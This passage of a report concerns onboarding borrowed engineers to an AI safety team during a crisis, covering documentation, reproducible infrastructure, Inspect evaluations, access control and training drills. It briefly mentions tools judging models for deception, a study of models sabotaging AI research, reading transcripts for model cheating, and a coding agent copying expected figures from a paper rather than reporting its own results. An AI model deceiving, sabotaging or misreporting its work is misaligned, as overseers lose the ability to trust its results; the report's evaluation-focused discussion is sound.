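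A team can put one person's name on each explanatory page and have that person reread it whenever the part it describes changes. This takes expert time, as the Ottawa students' work on their diagrams showed, so the team should keep few such pages. Readers can also see from the name whom to ask. This fails when the named person leaves or is too busy, which is likely in a crisis.

Newcomers can fix some of the documentation themselves. They follow the instructions literally and notice gaps that insiders have learned to work around. If each one corrects the page before moving on, the tenth engineer should have an easier time than the first. But a newcomer often can't tell a wrong page from their own mistake, so someone still has to check the correction. It also helps to have a colleague from another team try the guide in a quiet month, so that the first borrowed engineer doesn't have to find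 all the faults.

Kara and colleagues argue instead that an expert can quickly remake code tours when they go out of date. That may be enough for Bankhet, which is old and stable. In a research codebase that changes every week, an expert would have to keep finding half an hour to remake tours in the middle of a crisis. Dated records of decisions and failed experiments avoid most of this problem, because an account of why the team rejected a method in March stays true after the code changes.

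How much these measures save is unknown. *Cost, Benefits and Quality of Software Development Documentation* (2014), a systematic survey of about 40 years of research, calls for stronger evidence, especially on cost.

### What experts don't know to write down

A team's documentation could be accurate and still leave out what matters most. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) describes how laboratories learned to build a TEA laser, a kind of gas laser that researchers in Quebec had built first. In a Physics Today interview, *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins recalls that everyone who worked only from written articles failed, ending up with something that looked like a laser but produced no beam.

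The laser needed a large, heavy capacitor, a component that stores electric charge, and anyone working from the circuit diagram naturally put it on the bench. This made the lead from the capacitor to the top electrode too long, and the lead's inductance, or resistance to sudden changes in current, stopped the laser from working. People who had visited a laboratory with a working laser built a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode. The circuit diagram was correct, but it didn't show that the length of the lead mattered.

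The articles lacked knowledge that nobody had thought to include, but once someone understands the problem, a single sentence can describe it, such as "Keep this lead short." A log of failures helps here too, because a team can recover some of that knowledge by recording what goes wrong when outsiders try to repeat its work.

Other knowledge may be harder to write down. In a review of Collins's later book on the subject, Taber (2013) explains Collins's view that an important part of tacit knowledge belongs to a community rather than to any one member. On this view, an expert can't put all of it into words, and people learn it by taking part in the community. A safety team's sense of which results to distrust may be knowledge of this kind, since it grows out of many arguments over particular experiments.

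A recorded walkthrough can convey more than an article, though less than a visit. A video of the working laser would have shown the metal frame even if the speaker never mentioned it. A recording of a researcher running an experiment can likewise show which log they open first or which warning they ignore, details they might never think to put in a guide. Lacy can record an expert's voice and the files they select while explaining code to a colleague, and a model then turns the recording into an orderly tour. The comparison at Beko did not test this feature. The model may drop a detail that seems incidental, as the position of the capacitor did, so a team should also keep the original recording.

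Learners can't get feedback on their own work from a recording, which shows only the expert's apparatus on a day when it worked. An experienced visitor to one of the failing laboratories might have noticed the long lead at once. If tours and recordings cover the routine explanations, experts can use more of their mentor hours to sit with newcomers and look at what they have built.

That help matters even more when failure is hard to see. The laser builders knew they had failed because no beam appeared. Collins (2001) later studied physicists who measured the quality of sapphire, and found that other laboratories were delayed partly because they lacked tacit knowledge of how to make the measurements. Testing an AI model is more like measuring sapphire than building a laser. A guide can offer some protection if it includes the full settings and result of an experiment the team trusts. Newcomers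 can repeat that experiment first, and if their result differs, they know to ask for help before they run anything new.

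## What do standard tools and ready access save?

Newcomers often need help to repeat a trusted experiment because it depends on a library somebody installed by hand, a key in somebody's account or a folder only two people know about. Legible infrastructure means code, tools and permissions arranged so that a competent newcomer can find, run and change things without asking an insider.

### One rerun, six places to stop

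Suppose the researchers want to test a new model with an evaluation the team published last year, a set of questions that measures how often a model gives dangerous advice. The job goes to one of the ten borrowed engineers, who could get stuck in six places even though it sounds like a morning's work.

The code needs particular versions of Python and dozens of libraries, and a year later the newest versions may no longer work together. A lock file lists the exact version of every library, so the engineer can install those versions with one command. A container packages the code with its libraries and the parts of the operating system it needs.

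The engineer then needs a key for calling the model, an account on the computing cluster and permission to read the questions. Developers in the Microsoft survey complained about waiting for this kind of access. If the team grants access by role, a manager can give the engineer all of it by adding them to one group.

The questions may exist in three copies, one of which a researcher corrected after publication. A run registry prevents this confusion by keeping a searchable list of past runs, with each run's code version, data location, settings and results, and whether the team still trusts the run.

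Configuration errors are the easiest mistakes to miss when rerunning an evaluation. The published score may depend on the instructions given to the model, the length of its answers and the number of attempts per question. If the engineer guesses one of these settings wrong, the evaluation still produces a score. Saving the original settings in a file that the new run reads removes the need to guess.

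Launching the job may take several commands that insiders know by heart, such as those for reserving a machine, copying the data and starting the model. A script can run them all with one command. Finally, the engineer has to read the results. A standard log format lets the same viewer open every run, so the engineer doesn't have to learn a different format for each researcher's experiments.

Suppose each stop takes up half a day of the engineer's time and half an hour of a researcher's, so the rerun takes three extra days. In the earlier model of an eight-week crisis, the team gains about 4 weeks of work from ten engineers with these stops and almost 10 without them. This assumes that the engineers learn nothing useful by fixing the problems themselves, which may overstate the saving. But it also counts only the first experiment, and on an untidy team the same stops return with the next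 one.

### How often research code runs for a stranger

Several research groups have downloaded published code in bulk and tried to run it, roughly as a stranger without help would. The largest attempt, by Pimentel and colleagues, covered more than 860,000 Jupyter notebooks, which combine code with notes and output. About 24% ran to the end, but only 4% reproduced their original output, according to *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality* (2026).

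*A large-scale study on research code quality and execution* (Trisovic and colleagues, 2021) tested 9,078 scripts in R, a statistics language, from 2,109 packages that researchers had archived so that others could check their work. A quarter of the scripts ran unchanged. 40% ran after an automatic clean-up that installed missing libraries and removed file paths that exist only on the author's computer.

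Notebooks from biomedical papers did worse. Samuel and Mietchen (2022), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, tried to run 4,169 notebooks that listed their libraries in a standard file. The libraries installed for 2,684 of these, 396 then ran without an error, and 245 gave the original results. More notebooks failed after installation (2,288) than during it (1,485). In a larger run, Samuel and Mietchen (2023) again got fewer than one notebook in ten to finish.

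| Study | Code | Number tried | Ran without error | Same result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pimentel and colleagues | Notebooks on GitHub | Over 860,000 | 24% | 4% |
| Trisovic and colleagues | Archived R scripts | 9,078 | 25%, or 40% after clean-up | – |
| Samuel and Mietchen, first run | Biomedical notebooks | 4,169 | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| Samuel and Mietchen, second run | Biomedical notebooks | About 15,800 | 7.6% | 5.6% |

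These rates are too pessimistic for a borrowed engineer, who can correct a file path in a minute where an automatic test would record a failure. Many of the GitHub notebooks were also prototypes or teaching material that nobody meant to preserve. The figures are better evidence of how often someone new to the code has to stop and fix a problem than of how often they fail.

Containers remove some of these stops. Samuel, Mietchen and colleagues (2026), in *Containing the Reproducibility Gap*, built containers automatically for 443 notebooks from 116 repositories. This resolved two-thirds of the earlier failures caused by missing or conflicting libraries, but 53.7% of the notebooks still reproduced little of their original output, mostly because of other errors or randomness in the code. Their program also had to infer each environment years later and used Python 3.10 for code written for versions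 as old as 2.7. A team can avoid this guesswork by saving a container on the day an experiment works.

AI agents can repair code as they go, so their results are closer to what a competent newcomer might manage. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 221 tasks from 54 papers. For all but ten tasks, which had missing material, the researchers had already run the code three times and got identical results. Claude Code solved 93.4% of the tasks and Codex solved 62.1%. Claude Code fixed every missing library and misplaced file path that blocked its work, while Codex produced no answer for 17.8% of the tasks. Both agents ran on models that their makers have since replaced.

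Claude Code recognised all ten impossible tasks when it had only the code and data, but just 63.3% when it also had the published paper, because it tended to copy the expected number from the text. Ten tasks is a small sample, but a newcomer in a hurry could also wrongly accept the number the team expects. The engineer should therefore finish the rerun before opening the published result.

Machine-learning papers, which are closer to safety research, proved much harder to reproduce. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) had four agents try to reproduce one central result from each of 100 papers, and 73 of the 400 attempts succeeded. The best success rate for any one agent was 41% on papers released with their code, data and trained model, and 15% on papers released without code. *RECLAIM* left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so these rates understate what agents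 can do now. It also had no human attempts for comparison, and some failures may be due to problems in the papers.

The agent used the original researchers' launch script in 58 of the 73 successful attempts (79%) and 160 of the 299 failed ones (54%). That supports one-command launches, though papers with a good script may also be better organized in other ways. Stronger agents were less likely to rebuild a method without checking it, but no less likely to measure the wrong released file or model. For seven papers, the released configuration or model description contradicted the paper.

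People working with AI agents still get mixed results. At an event in 2026, 1,221 participants spent 19 days trying to reproduce 2,226 papers from ICML, a machine-learning conference. An automatic judge confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers but every claim in only 266 (about 12%), according to a summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*. Separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

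Agents can now fix many of the problems that a lock file or container would have prevented. They can't grant themselves permissions, and they can't determine which copy of the data the team trusts if nobody recorded it. A team with little time should therefore start with access, the run registry and saved settings.

### How an Inspect evaluation works

For tests of language models, a team doesn't have to build all of this itself. In May 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, released its evaluation software, Inspect, for anyone to use. An Inspect evaluation has three main parts:

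- The dataset is a table of samples. Each has an input, usually a question, and a target, which is the right answer or guidance for grading.
- The solver is the procedure that produces an answer. It can simply send the question to the model, or it can be an agent that uses tools over many steps.
- The scorer grades the answer, for example by looking for the target in the text or by asking a model to judge.

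One example in AISI's *Tutorial* tests advice about computer security. A sample asks how to store passwords safely, and the target names suitable methods of scrambling them. Since a correct answer can take many forms, a model does the grading. A simplified version, without the lines that load Inspect, looks like this:

```python
@task
def security_advice():
    return Task(
        dataset=json_dataset("questions.json"),
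        solver=generate(),
        scorer=model_graded_fact(),
    )
```

The engineer runs it on a new model by naming that model in the command:

```
inspect eval security_advice.py --model provider/new-model
```

Someone who knows this pattern knows where to look in another team's evaluation for the questions, the tools and the definition of success. The *Tutorial*'s hacking test is a longer program than the password example, but it has the same parts. The dataset contains puzzles with a hidden piece of text. The solver is an agent that can run commands inside a container and has a limit of 30 messages. The scorer checks whether the hidden text appears in the agent's answer.

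An engineer who has read the code can still rerun it incorrectly, though. In the short example, the model under test also grades its own answers, because Inspect defaults to this when nobody names another grader. Changing only the model's name therefore also changes the grader, so the new score isn't comparable with the published one, even though nothing in the output looks wrong.

Saved settings let an engineer repeat a run on a new model by supplying only the new model's name. AISI's *Tasks* explains that Inspect can export a run's settings from its log to a file. The team can then remove the tested model's name from the file and keep everything else. If the original run had no separate grader, someone also has to add the old model to the file as the grader. Exporting from the log is safer than copying settings from the code, because a forgotten defaults file in a parent folder can override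 the code without the engineer noticing.

The file should also identify the exact version of the test. AISI's *Evals*, a catalogue of ready-made evaluations, has two entries for SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test. Frontier-CS, a set of computer science problems, has 238 samples in one version and 172 in another. A newcomer told to "run Frontier-CS on the new model" may not know to ask which version the researcher means.

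### Who uses the shared tools

By June 2026 Inspect had more than 240 contributors, and its companion library, Inspect Evals, offered over 200 evaluations. Arcadia Impact, a separate organisation, maintains that library under contract to AISI, according to Jay, its head of technology and standards. AISI says other government institutions also use Inspect.

Two established evaluation groups chose Inspect over their own software. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* describes a three-month trial, after which the group decided to build all new evaluations in Inspect, partly because converting evaluations for partners who used other software had been painful. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, now recommends Inspect over its own tool, Vivaria, for new projects and is moving its existing work to Inspect.

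METR has also built a platform on top of Inspect that deals with most of the six stops. According to METR's *Inspect Hawk*, a user lists tasks, agents and models in one file, and the platform runs every combination. It creates a fresh software environment for each set of runs, manages the keys for calling models and stores the results in a searchable database. The example in METR's *Running Evaluations* specifies the exact version of the evaluation code and takes a single command to start.

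A smaller team can copy parts of such a system. In June 2026 AISI published an Engineering Playbook on the infrastructure around Inspect. AISI says this infrastructure is "rarely documented" and that every serious team builds it from scratch. The playbook covers isolating untrusted code, controlling calls to outside models, giving researchers machines and data, and running very large models. It links to the code AISI has released, and a team can adopt one part without the rest.

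Anthropic's Petri tests models through conversation rather than a fixed list of questions. One model acts as an auditor, inventing a situation and conversing with the model under test, and another judges the transcript for behaviour such as deception. For Petri's release in October 2025, Anthropic tried it on 14 models with 111 starting instructions, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and AISI has used it to study whether models sabotage AI research. In May 2026 Anthropic handed it to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit whose tools include Inspect. A newcomer can start an audit with a short written instruction, but someone experienced still has to decide whether the judge's scores are meaningful.

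TransformerLens, an open-source library that researchers use to study what happens inside models, gives the internal values of many open models the same names, so code written to examine one model often works on another with few changes. New kinds of model may need extra work before the library supports them, which could delay the team if the crisis involves one.

None of the adoption figures measure how much sooner newcomers become useful when a team uses a standard tool. They plausibly do become useful sooner, because engineers borrowed from another group that uses Inspect already know the pattern, and new engineers at Google named unfamiliar technology as a main hindrance. A manager could test this easily by timing a few people who know Inspect and a few who don't on the same rerun.

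### What a standard costs

Apollo Research switched to Inspect despite drawbacks that it acknowledged. Its own software suited its needs more closely, checked data types more strictly and was quicker to extend because nobody outside had to agree to changes. Apollo also expected moving old evaluations to take weeks and introduce new bugs. It switched partly because Inspect's developers often answered complex questions within hours. In a crisis that affects every safety team at once, those developers may have less time to help.

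The constraint matters most for unusual experiments. A test of one model's answers fits the three parts easily, but an experiment that changes a model's training halfway through may not, and forcing it to fit can make the code harder to read than a plain script. A better rule is to use the standard for routine tests, which newcomers are most likely to run, and let researchers leave it when they have a reason. Even an unusual experiment can save its settings in the registry and its results in the usual log format.

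Teams that share tools also share their bugs. AISI's changelog for Inspect includes a fix for a log-reading function that missed samples added while an evaluation was running, and another for agents' commands that bypassed transcript recording. Two teams that rely on the same faulty function can get the same wrong answer and take their agreement as confirmation. Users of a popular tool will probably find such bugs sooner than a small team would find its own, but until then the bugs affect more teams.

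A team can protect itself by keeping the same tool version throughout a study and rereading a few dozen transcripts by hand, without the standard scorer. The US Department of Energy similarly recommends fixing the version of any third-party tool for AI agents and reviewing the tool again before each update. It says to treat these tools as software that runs with the user's own permissions.

### Quick access without an open door

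Easy access also helps an intruder who steals a newcomer's password. In a safety team, that could expose an unreleased model or instructions for making it do harm. A careless newcomer can also delete results or start a thousand expensive jobs. Giving everyone full access on the first morning saves the team a few days, but the resulting harm could far outweigh that saving.

Graded permissions reduce that risk. METR's *Security* describes separate groups for models and for code. A person's groups determine which models they can use and which results they can read, so nobody can get around a restriction by opening someone else's log. By default, a user without any group can use only public models. METR can also limit a run to the models listed in that run's settings, even if the person who started it has wider access. Because the platform calls models on users' behalf, newcomers don't need to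 hold the companies' keys.

For the team of eight, three groups might be enough:

| Group | What members can do | Who belongs to it |
|---|---|---|
| Starter | Run approved evaluations on public models, up to a spending limit | Every borrowed engineer from the first morning |
| Evaluator | Test the unreleased model and read the results | Engineers the team vetted before the crisis |
| Maintainer | Change shared tools, delete data and handle the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model | A few established staff |

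The starter group won't be enough in the example, because the crisis concerns an unreleased model. The team therefore has to choose likely helpers and vet them while there is time. Vetting colleagues at the same company may take a short review by the security staff, but government clearance is much slower.

Limits on use protect against honest mistakes. METR's platform has an optional guard that refuses new jobs once a user has 128 waiting or running, unless the user overrides it. Inspect can stop an evaluation's samples at a set cost, time or number of messages. METR describes its limits on running work as guardrails against mistakes, not a security boundary, so they don't replace permissions.

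Temporary helpers should have accounts that expire. In METR's system, deactivating someone in the central staff directory also removes their database login and group memberships. A team can use a similar setup to end a borrowed engineer's access after eight weeks unless a researcher renews it. Two people should be able to renew accounts, or one researcher's absence could lock out ten engineers during the crisis.

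Creating accounts too early poses a different risk, because nobody is likely to notice an intruder using an account whose owner hasn't arrived. The team can set up the groups and finish the vetting months ahead, but keep the accounts disabled until the engineers are needed. Every few months, someone should enable one and attempt the rerun with it, because changes to the cluster may break permissions that used to work.

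## What can a playbook or short course teach before people start work?

A borrowed engineer whose account works on the first morning still has to learn what to do with it. Without a plan, all ten borrowed engineers will take their questions to whichever researcher looks least busy. An onboarding playbook puts the plan in writing. *Onboarding Software Developers and Teams in Three Globally Distributed Legacy Projects* (Britto, Cruzes and colleagues) lists the usual contents as a timeline, goals, responsibilities and the support available to each newcomer. It also cites research in which companies with successful onboarding had more formal programmes, though those companies may do other things well too.

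### A sample playbook

The playbook below is an invented example for the team of eight and its ten engineers. Much of the work comes before anyone arrives. Months ahead, the team chooses likely helpers, agrees terms with their managers and finishes the security checks. Each helper spends a day or two learning the evaluation software on a public model. In the last week, they receive the glossary, a page about the crisis and the name of their supervisor. They also log in once the afternoon before they start, which leaves an evening to fix anything that fails.

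On the first day, the aim is for everyone to produce one result that the team already knows to be right.

| Time | What the engineers do | Researchers' time, in total |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Check in, open every system on a list and report what fails | 0.5 hours |
| 9:30 | Hear what has gone wrong, what the team knows, who decides and what nobody may touch | 0.5 hours |
| 10:00 | Repeat a trusted experiment from its saved settings and compare the results | 1 hour |
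| 13:00 | Follow a code tour of that experiment | None |
| 14:00 | Score 20 of the model's answers by hand, without seeing the team's scores | None |
| 15:30 | Discuss the disagreements in two groups of five | 2 hours |
| 16:30 | Correct the playbook, and name one thing that still makes no sense | 1 hour |

The discussion at 15:30 takes the most time from experts because it covers judgement, which the team can't easily write down. By the end of the week, each engineer should have finished something useful.

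| Day | What the engineers do | Researchers' time, in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Look for a fault that a researcher has planted in a copy of the experiment | 2.5 hours |
| 3 | Take a first task from the queue and explain their plan before starting | 2.5 hours |
| 4 | Work on the task, with a researcher watching each of them for half an hour | 5 hours |
| 5 | Hand in a one-page result, which a researcher checks with them | 5 hours |

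A good fault to plant, such as a change of grader, leaves the output looking normal. An engineer who misses it can still do useful work but needs someone to review the results. On the fifth day, the researcher decides what each engineer may do alone. Someone who is badly stuck can go back to their old team.

The plan takes 20 hours of the researchers' time. That is two hours per engineer, out of the 40 that the earlier example allowed for each newcomer's whole ramp-up. Unplanned questions will add to this. If they triple the total to 60 hours, two supervisors will each spend three-quarters of their week on newcomers, so the team should free those two from other work in advance.

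### How firefighters organise strangers

Emergency services have a more developed answer to the same problem in the Incident Command System, which puts people from many organisations under one temporary command. In 1970, wildfires in California killed 16 people and destroyed 885 homes. The agencies that fought them had no common language or communication system and often worked at cross-purposes. According to *From Forest Fires to Hurricane Katrina* (Moynihan, 2007), they then designed the system. It became national policy in the United States in 2004.

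The system relies on a few practices, which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) teaches in a short online course, *NIMS Management Characteristic*. Every agency uses the same names for jobs, equipment and places, so a crew from another state knows what a staging area is. The roles are also standard. The commander usually oversees sections for operations, planning, logistics and finance, and posts are added only as the incident grows. A safety team could define roles such as "evaluation runner" or "transcript reviewer" in the same way, so a newcomer could fill one without negotiating what it involves.

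Each person reports to exactly one supervisor, which prevents conflicting orders. In FEMA's *NIMS Management*, a supervisor directs three to seven people, ideally no more than five, though FEMA says incidents often call for other ratios. At five per supervisor, ten engineers need two supervising researchers. If the engineers coordinate only with their supervisors, they add ten communication links to the team instead of the 125 that Brooks's formula predicts. They can work this way only if their tasks are separate.

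Responders come only when someone in authority has asked for them, because uninvited helpers overburden the commander. This rule would also be useful in a company where many engineers want to help with an emergency. Responders check in when they arrive. In longer incidents, the commander also writes a plan for the next period, often 24 hours. When command passes to someone else, the new commander gets a briefing and everyone is told about the change.

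Finally, a commander needs to know what a stranger can do. FEMA's *National Incident Management System Guideline for the National Qualification System* (2017) bases qualification on position task books, which list the tasks each job requires. An evaluator watches the trainee do each task, in an exercise or a real incident, and records the result. An official or a review board then reviews the record and certifies the person for the job, and the home organisation issues a card or badge. FEMA prefers this to counting courses or exam scores because somebody has seen the person do the work. The planted fault in the sample playbook could be one entry in a safety team's task book.

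These devices don't work equally well everywhere. After the 2001 attack on the Pentagon, fire departments from Virginia and Washington, D.C., which both knew the Incident Command System, received the same instruction to report to a set-up point. The Virginia crews joined the command, but the Washington crews drove past the set-up point and formed their own. Moynihan thinks the most obvious explanation is that the Virginia crews had worked closely with the county fire department in charge and the Washington crews had not. This is only one case, and the departments may have differed in other ways.

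*A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS*, by Buck, Trainor and Aguirre, examined nine disasters and found that the system works best when its users already belong to a community and the demands are routine for them. Investigating an AI model that misbehaves for unknown reasons is not routine. A safety team can borrow the system's reporting lines and task books, but they will help more with running standard tests than with interpreting the results.

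### Fifteen hours of training for intensive care

During the COVID-19 pandemic, intensive care units (ICUs) needed far more specialists than hospitals had, while cancelled operations left other doctors and nurses free. Many hospitals gave them just-in-time training, a short course on what they would need on their next shifts, and then put them to work under specialists.

*Rapid cycle training for non-critical care physicians* (Bakhsh, Asiri and colleagues, 2023) describes one such course in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia. It took about 10 hours online and 5 hours in a simulation centre, where groups of up to five practised on mannequins and then treated a simulated patient. The course ran seven times in June and July 2020 and trained 113 people. Of the 65 who let the researchers use their results, 58 were still in specialist training, so most of the 113 probably were too.

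| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test, out of 20 | 14.9 | 18.8 |
| Self-rated confidence, out of 10 | 5.0 | 8.8 |
| Observed skill with protective equipment, out of 3 | – | 2.8 |
| Observed skill in basic airway care, out of 3 | – | 2.3 |
| Observed skill with a ventilator, out of 3 | – | 2.0 |

The pass mark for skill was 2, which meant "sufficient, but needs further practice". The average score for ventilators was barely above that, and the spread of scores implies that some people, perhaps as many as a fifth, fell below it. Yet confidence rose by three-quarters after one simulated patient. A hospital that asked people only how ready they felt would have learned little about who could set a ventilator.

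The knowledge test did not measure what people learned from the online part of the course, because everyone first took it after finishing that part. Bakhsh and colleagues did not track the doctors' work on the wards, so the effect on patients is unknown. Larger courses tend to have weaker measures. *Mass online training of health care workers during COVID-19* describes six online courses with 10,425 registrants, but participants rated their own skill and confidence.

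People forget some of what they learn in such courses. In Sierra Leone, health workers' average knowledge score rose from 53% to 85% after a basic emergency course, according to *Applying the WHO-ICRC BEC course to train emergency and inpatient healthcare workers*. Six months later the average was 73%, a loss of more than a third of the gain. Only 15 of the 31 people tested after the course took the six-month test, and those who had forgotten most may have stayed away.

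Hospitals used short courses to teach nurses to work safely, not to make them specialists. In *Challenges of Redeployment to ICU*, a study of nurses' experience, one trainer said "we're teaching them to be safe at the bedside". Nurses without ICU experience learned which readings to watch and at what level to call for help, and laminated pages at each bed covered critical procedures. The nurses found hands-on training more effective than videos. *Nursing Leadership During COVID-19* describes a military hospital that combined online modules with a two-hour simulation and then had each nurse work beside an ICU nurse.

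A safety team could set similar thresholds so that people who can't yet judge a result know when to ask. For example, an engineer might have to stop and call a researcher if more than 2% of an evaluation's samples fail to run, or if a score moves by more than ten points between two versions of a model.

Tiered staffing spreads specialists across more patients. In the US Society of Critical Care Medicine's proposed model, one experienced ICU physician supervises four teams that include doctors from other fields, according to AONL's *SCCM proposes tiered staffing for critical care*. *Nursing Surge Capacity Strategies for Management of Critically Ill Adults with COVID-19* gives the load as 24 patients per team, so one physician oversees the care of 96.

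*A Nursing Care Model for Surge Capacity Management in Intensive Care Units* describes a hospital in Qatif, Saudi Arabia, that was more cautious in practice when it expanded from 20 ICU beds to 50. Of the 70 nurses it deployed, 20 were ICU nurses acting as instructors, 30 came from other kinds of critical care, and only 20 had just taken the rapid course. Most of the added staff therefore needed little new knowledge, and there was an instructor for every beginner. The team of eight could do the equivalent by borrowing mainly from groups that already evaluate models.

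The evidence on deaths is mixed. *Case fatality inequalities of critically ill COVID-19 patients* found that, among 14,513 patients in French ICUs, mortality was higher in hospitals with less ICU experience before the pandemic. But *Patient care in rapid-expansion intensive care units during the COVID-19 pandemic crisis* found no significant difference in mortality between regular ICUs and operating rooms that a hospital had converted into ICUs in under ten days and ran with few critical care staff. *Temporary ICUs during the COVID-19 pandemic first wave* also found similar mortality in a Paris hospital's regular and temporary ICUs, where ICU and anaesthesia staff worked under a common protocol. It covers only 59 patients there, and the temporary units did not take those who needed the most complex machines.

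These studies suggest that supervised newcomers can give adequate care, but they can't show how much the training helped. The newcomers also had years of medical education. Mistakes may be harder to notice in technical work, because a faulty experiment doesn't set off an alarm as a ventilator can.

### Mentors after the course

Software research offers a closer comparison, though there too the effects of training are hard to separate from those of supervision. In 2013, Facebook placed about 120 students in nine open-source projects. An experienced developer from each project taught them at a three-day kickoff in California, then suggested small tasks and reviewed their code remotely. In *The Role of Mentoring and Project Characteristics for Onboarding*, Fagerholm, Guinea and colleagues compared the students in four of the projects with other newcomers over 16 weeks. Judging by the paper's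 totals, the students made 2.2 to 2.4 times as many commits (saved changes to the code), although its text says "about three times".

Mentoring probably explains only part of that gap. The universities had selected the students, many of whom worked on the projects as part of a course, while other newcomers may have wanted to fix one bug and leave. However, the comparison left out unmentored newcomers who never made a commit, which makes mentoring's effect look smaller.

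The condition of the project also mattered. Students in Ruby on Rails, the oldest and largest of the four, made 40 commits, while those in Kotlin KJ2K, the youngest and smallest, made 11. Other newcomers made 17 and 5, almost the same ratio. Mentors seem to have helped about equally across projects, but they didn't make up for whatever held newcomers back in the younger one. Teams therefore have a reason to prepare the code as well as the mentors.

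Fagerholm and colleagues observed that mentoring took significant time and effort, but they did not count the hours. They suggest limiting how long mentoring lasts and giving mentors something in return, such as help with neglected tasks. In a crisis, a new engineer mentored by a researcher could give back some of that time in the first week by taking over the researcher's routine test runs.

### What a reserve can learn in advance

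A reserve, here, is a list of people outside the team who have agreed to help in a crisis. Long before a crisis, they can learn general skills such as writing an Inspect evaluation, judging whether a difference between two scores could be chance, and reading a transcript for signs that a model has cheated. But nobody can teach them months ahead what only the team will know by then, such as which of its recent results to trust.

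The ramp-up model can be used to estimate how much output a team loses if a course delays urgent work. If the ten engineers take a two-day course at the start of the eight-week crisis and then need 12 weeks to ramp up, each produces about 2.4 weeks of work instead of 2.7, so the team loses almost three weeks in total. To make up for this, the course would have to cut the ramp-up to less than 10.8 weeks. If the engineers take the course before the crisis, any reduction in ramp-up time benefits the team, though their usual employers lose the two days.

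AI safety already has longer courses that could supply such a reserve. ARENA, a full-time programme in London lasting about four to five weeks, teaches engineers to build and examine small language models, train models by reinforcement learning and write evaluations, including with Inspect. Its exercises are free online, so a company could have its likely helpers do only the chapter on evaluations. MATS pairs each participant with an experienced researcher for a project of roughly ten to twelve weeks, which gives more practice in judging results but takes far more mentor time. BlueDot Impact's online courses are lighter and are mostly reading and discussion.

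These programmes prepare people for careers in the field, and they mostly report participants' own ratings and where alumni go to work. Both are weak evidence of how quickly someone could do useful work in a crisis. The Jeddah course shows how much participants' confidence can exceed their skill, and the programmes choose promising applicants, many of whom might have found such jobs anyway. A better test would give alumni and equally experienced engineers who did not attend the same unfamiliar evaluation, and compare how long each group takes to get a correct result.

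If skills fade as quickly as they did in Sierra Leone, a reserve also needs refreshers. Half a day every six months might be enough for people who program for a living, since they are more likely to forget the particular tool than how to program. The tool will also have changed between sessions.

### Rehearsing the playbook

A playbook, like a setup guide, needs a trial by someone from outside the team. A timed drill can provide one:

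1. The team borrows an engineer for a day who has the right background but has never seen its code. The engineer gets the playbook and a newcomer's account.
2. A researcher watches, writes down every stop and how long it lasts, and helps only after 15 minutes without progress.
3. The researcher records when the engineer first logs in, first completes a run and first matches the trusted result, and how many minutes of help that took.
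4. The team fixes the longest stops and repeats the drill a few months later with someone else, since the first engineer now knows the answers.

The list of places where the outsider got stuck is more useful than the total time, which depends heavily on who the outsider is. A later drill with three people at once can expose problems that a drill with one person would miss, such as delays when a single researcher has to approve every request.

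Each drill takes about two days of work. In the previous section's example, six stops in one rerun took up about six weeks of work in total across ten engineers, so removing one would save about a week. A drill that finds one such stop is worth running only if the chance of a crisis before the fix goes out of date is above 40%. If it finds four, a 10% chance is enough. The first drill is likely to find the most stops, so later ones can be less frequent.

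Drills can also prepare the researchers. Staff at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, once discussed "fire drills" in which they would spend a day or a week pretending that a particular event had happened. In one scenario, a leading company announces that it has a system that can pass for human in conversation and will demonstrate it in a week. Journalists want interviews, and the safety community is meeting that evening. The staff never got around to running a drill. A related idea was to take the group's goals for the next two months and see how much it could do in a week.

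Emergency services run such exercises, and responders speak well of them. Oklahoma officials had trained together in Maryland the year before the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, and several told investigators that they had got to know and trust one another there. In Arlington, Virginia, the fire department had helped build a team for chemical and biological attacks. The attack on the Pentagon was neither chemical nor biological, but the incident commander credited the relationships formed during that planning. These are recollections from responses that went well, so they may overstate how much the exercises helped.

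Exercises are also easy to postpone. Moynihan reports that FEMA struggled for five years to fund a simulated hurricane in Louisiana, and that the exercise left out evacuation before the storm. FEMA delayed a follow-up workshop until shortly before Hurricane Katrina because it could not find $15,000 for travel. A safety team is likely to put off its drills too unless someone sets the dates and arranges to borrow the outsider well in advance.

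### Arrangements that take months

Some preparations can take longer than a crisis lasts. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's 2025 paper *Building AI Surge Capacity* examined how the US government could bring in outside AI experts during a national emergency. Even the government's faster hiring routes routinely take three to six months. A Secret clearance takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more. Building passes, computers and accounts normally take another few weeks. Most of these experts could not start work before an eight-week crisis ended.

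The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposes a reserve corps of experts who complete hiring and security clearance in advance, then keep their ordinary jobs until the government calls them up. "Zero-hour" contracts, which employ people without guaranteeing them work, could serve the same purpose. Former officials warned that civilian reserves are especially prone to poor coordination, so the institute suggests joint exercises, perhaps twice a year and alongside AI conferences that many members would attend anyway. Clearances would also need upkeep, because a contractor who goes 24 months without access to classified information needs a new one.

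Many experts hold shares in AI companies, which can create conflicts of interest, and few would sell them for a few weeks of public service. Their employers may also refuse to release them, because they need these people more in a crisis. The proposals for a reserve corps rest largely on interviews and comparisons with other reserves, and nobody has tried one in an AI emergency.

A team that borrows colleagues within one company avoids federal hiring rules, but it still needs their managers' consent. The managers should agree in writing how many people they will lend, for how long and what happens if both teams need them. The team also has to list more potential helpers than it wants. If each person has a 60% chance of being free, it needs 17 names to get ten helpers on average, and more if the same crisis would keep many of them busy on their own teams.

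## How can work be divided so that newcomers can take a piece?

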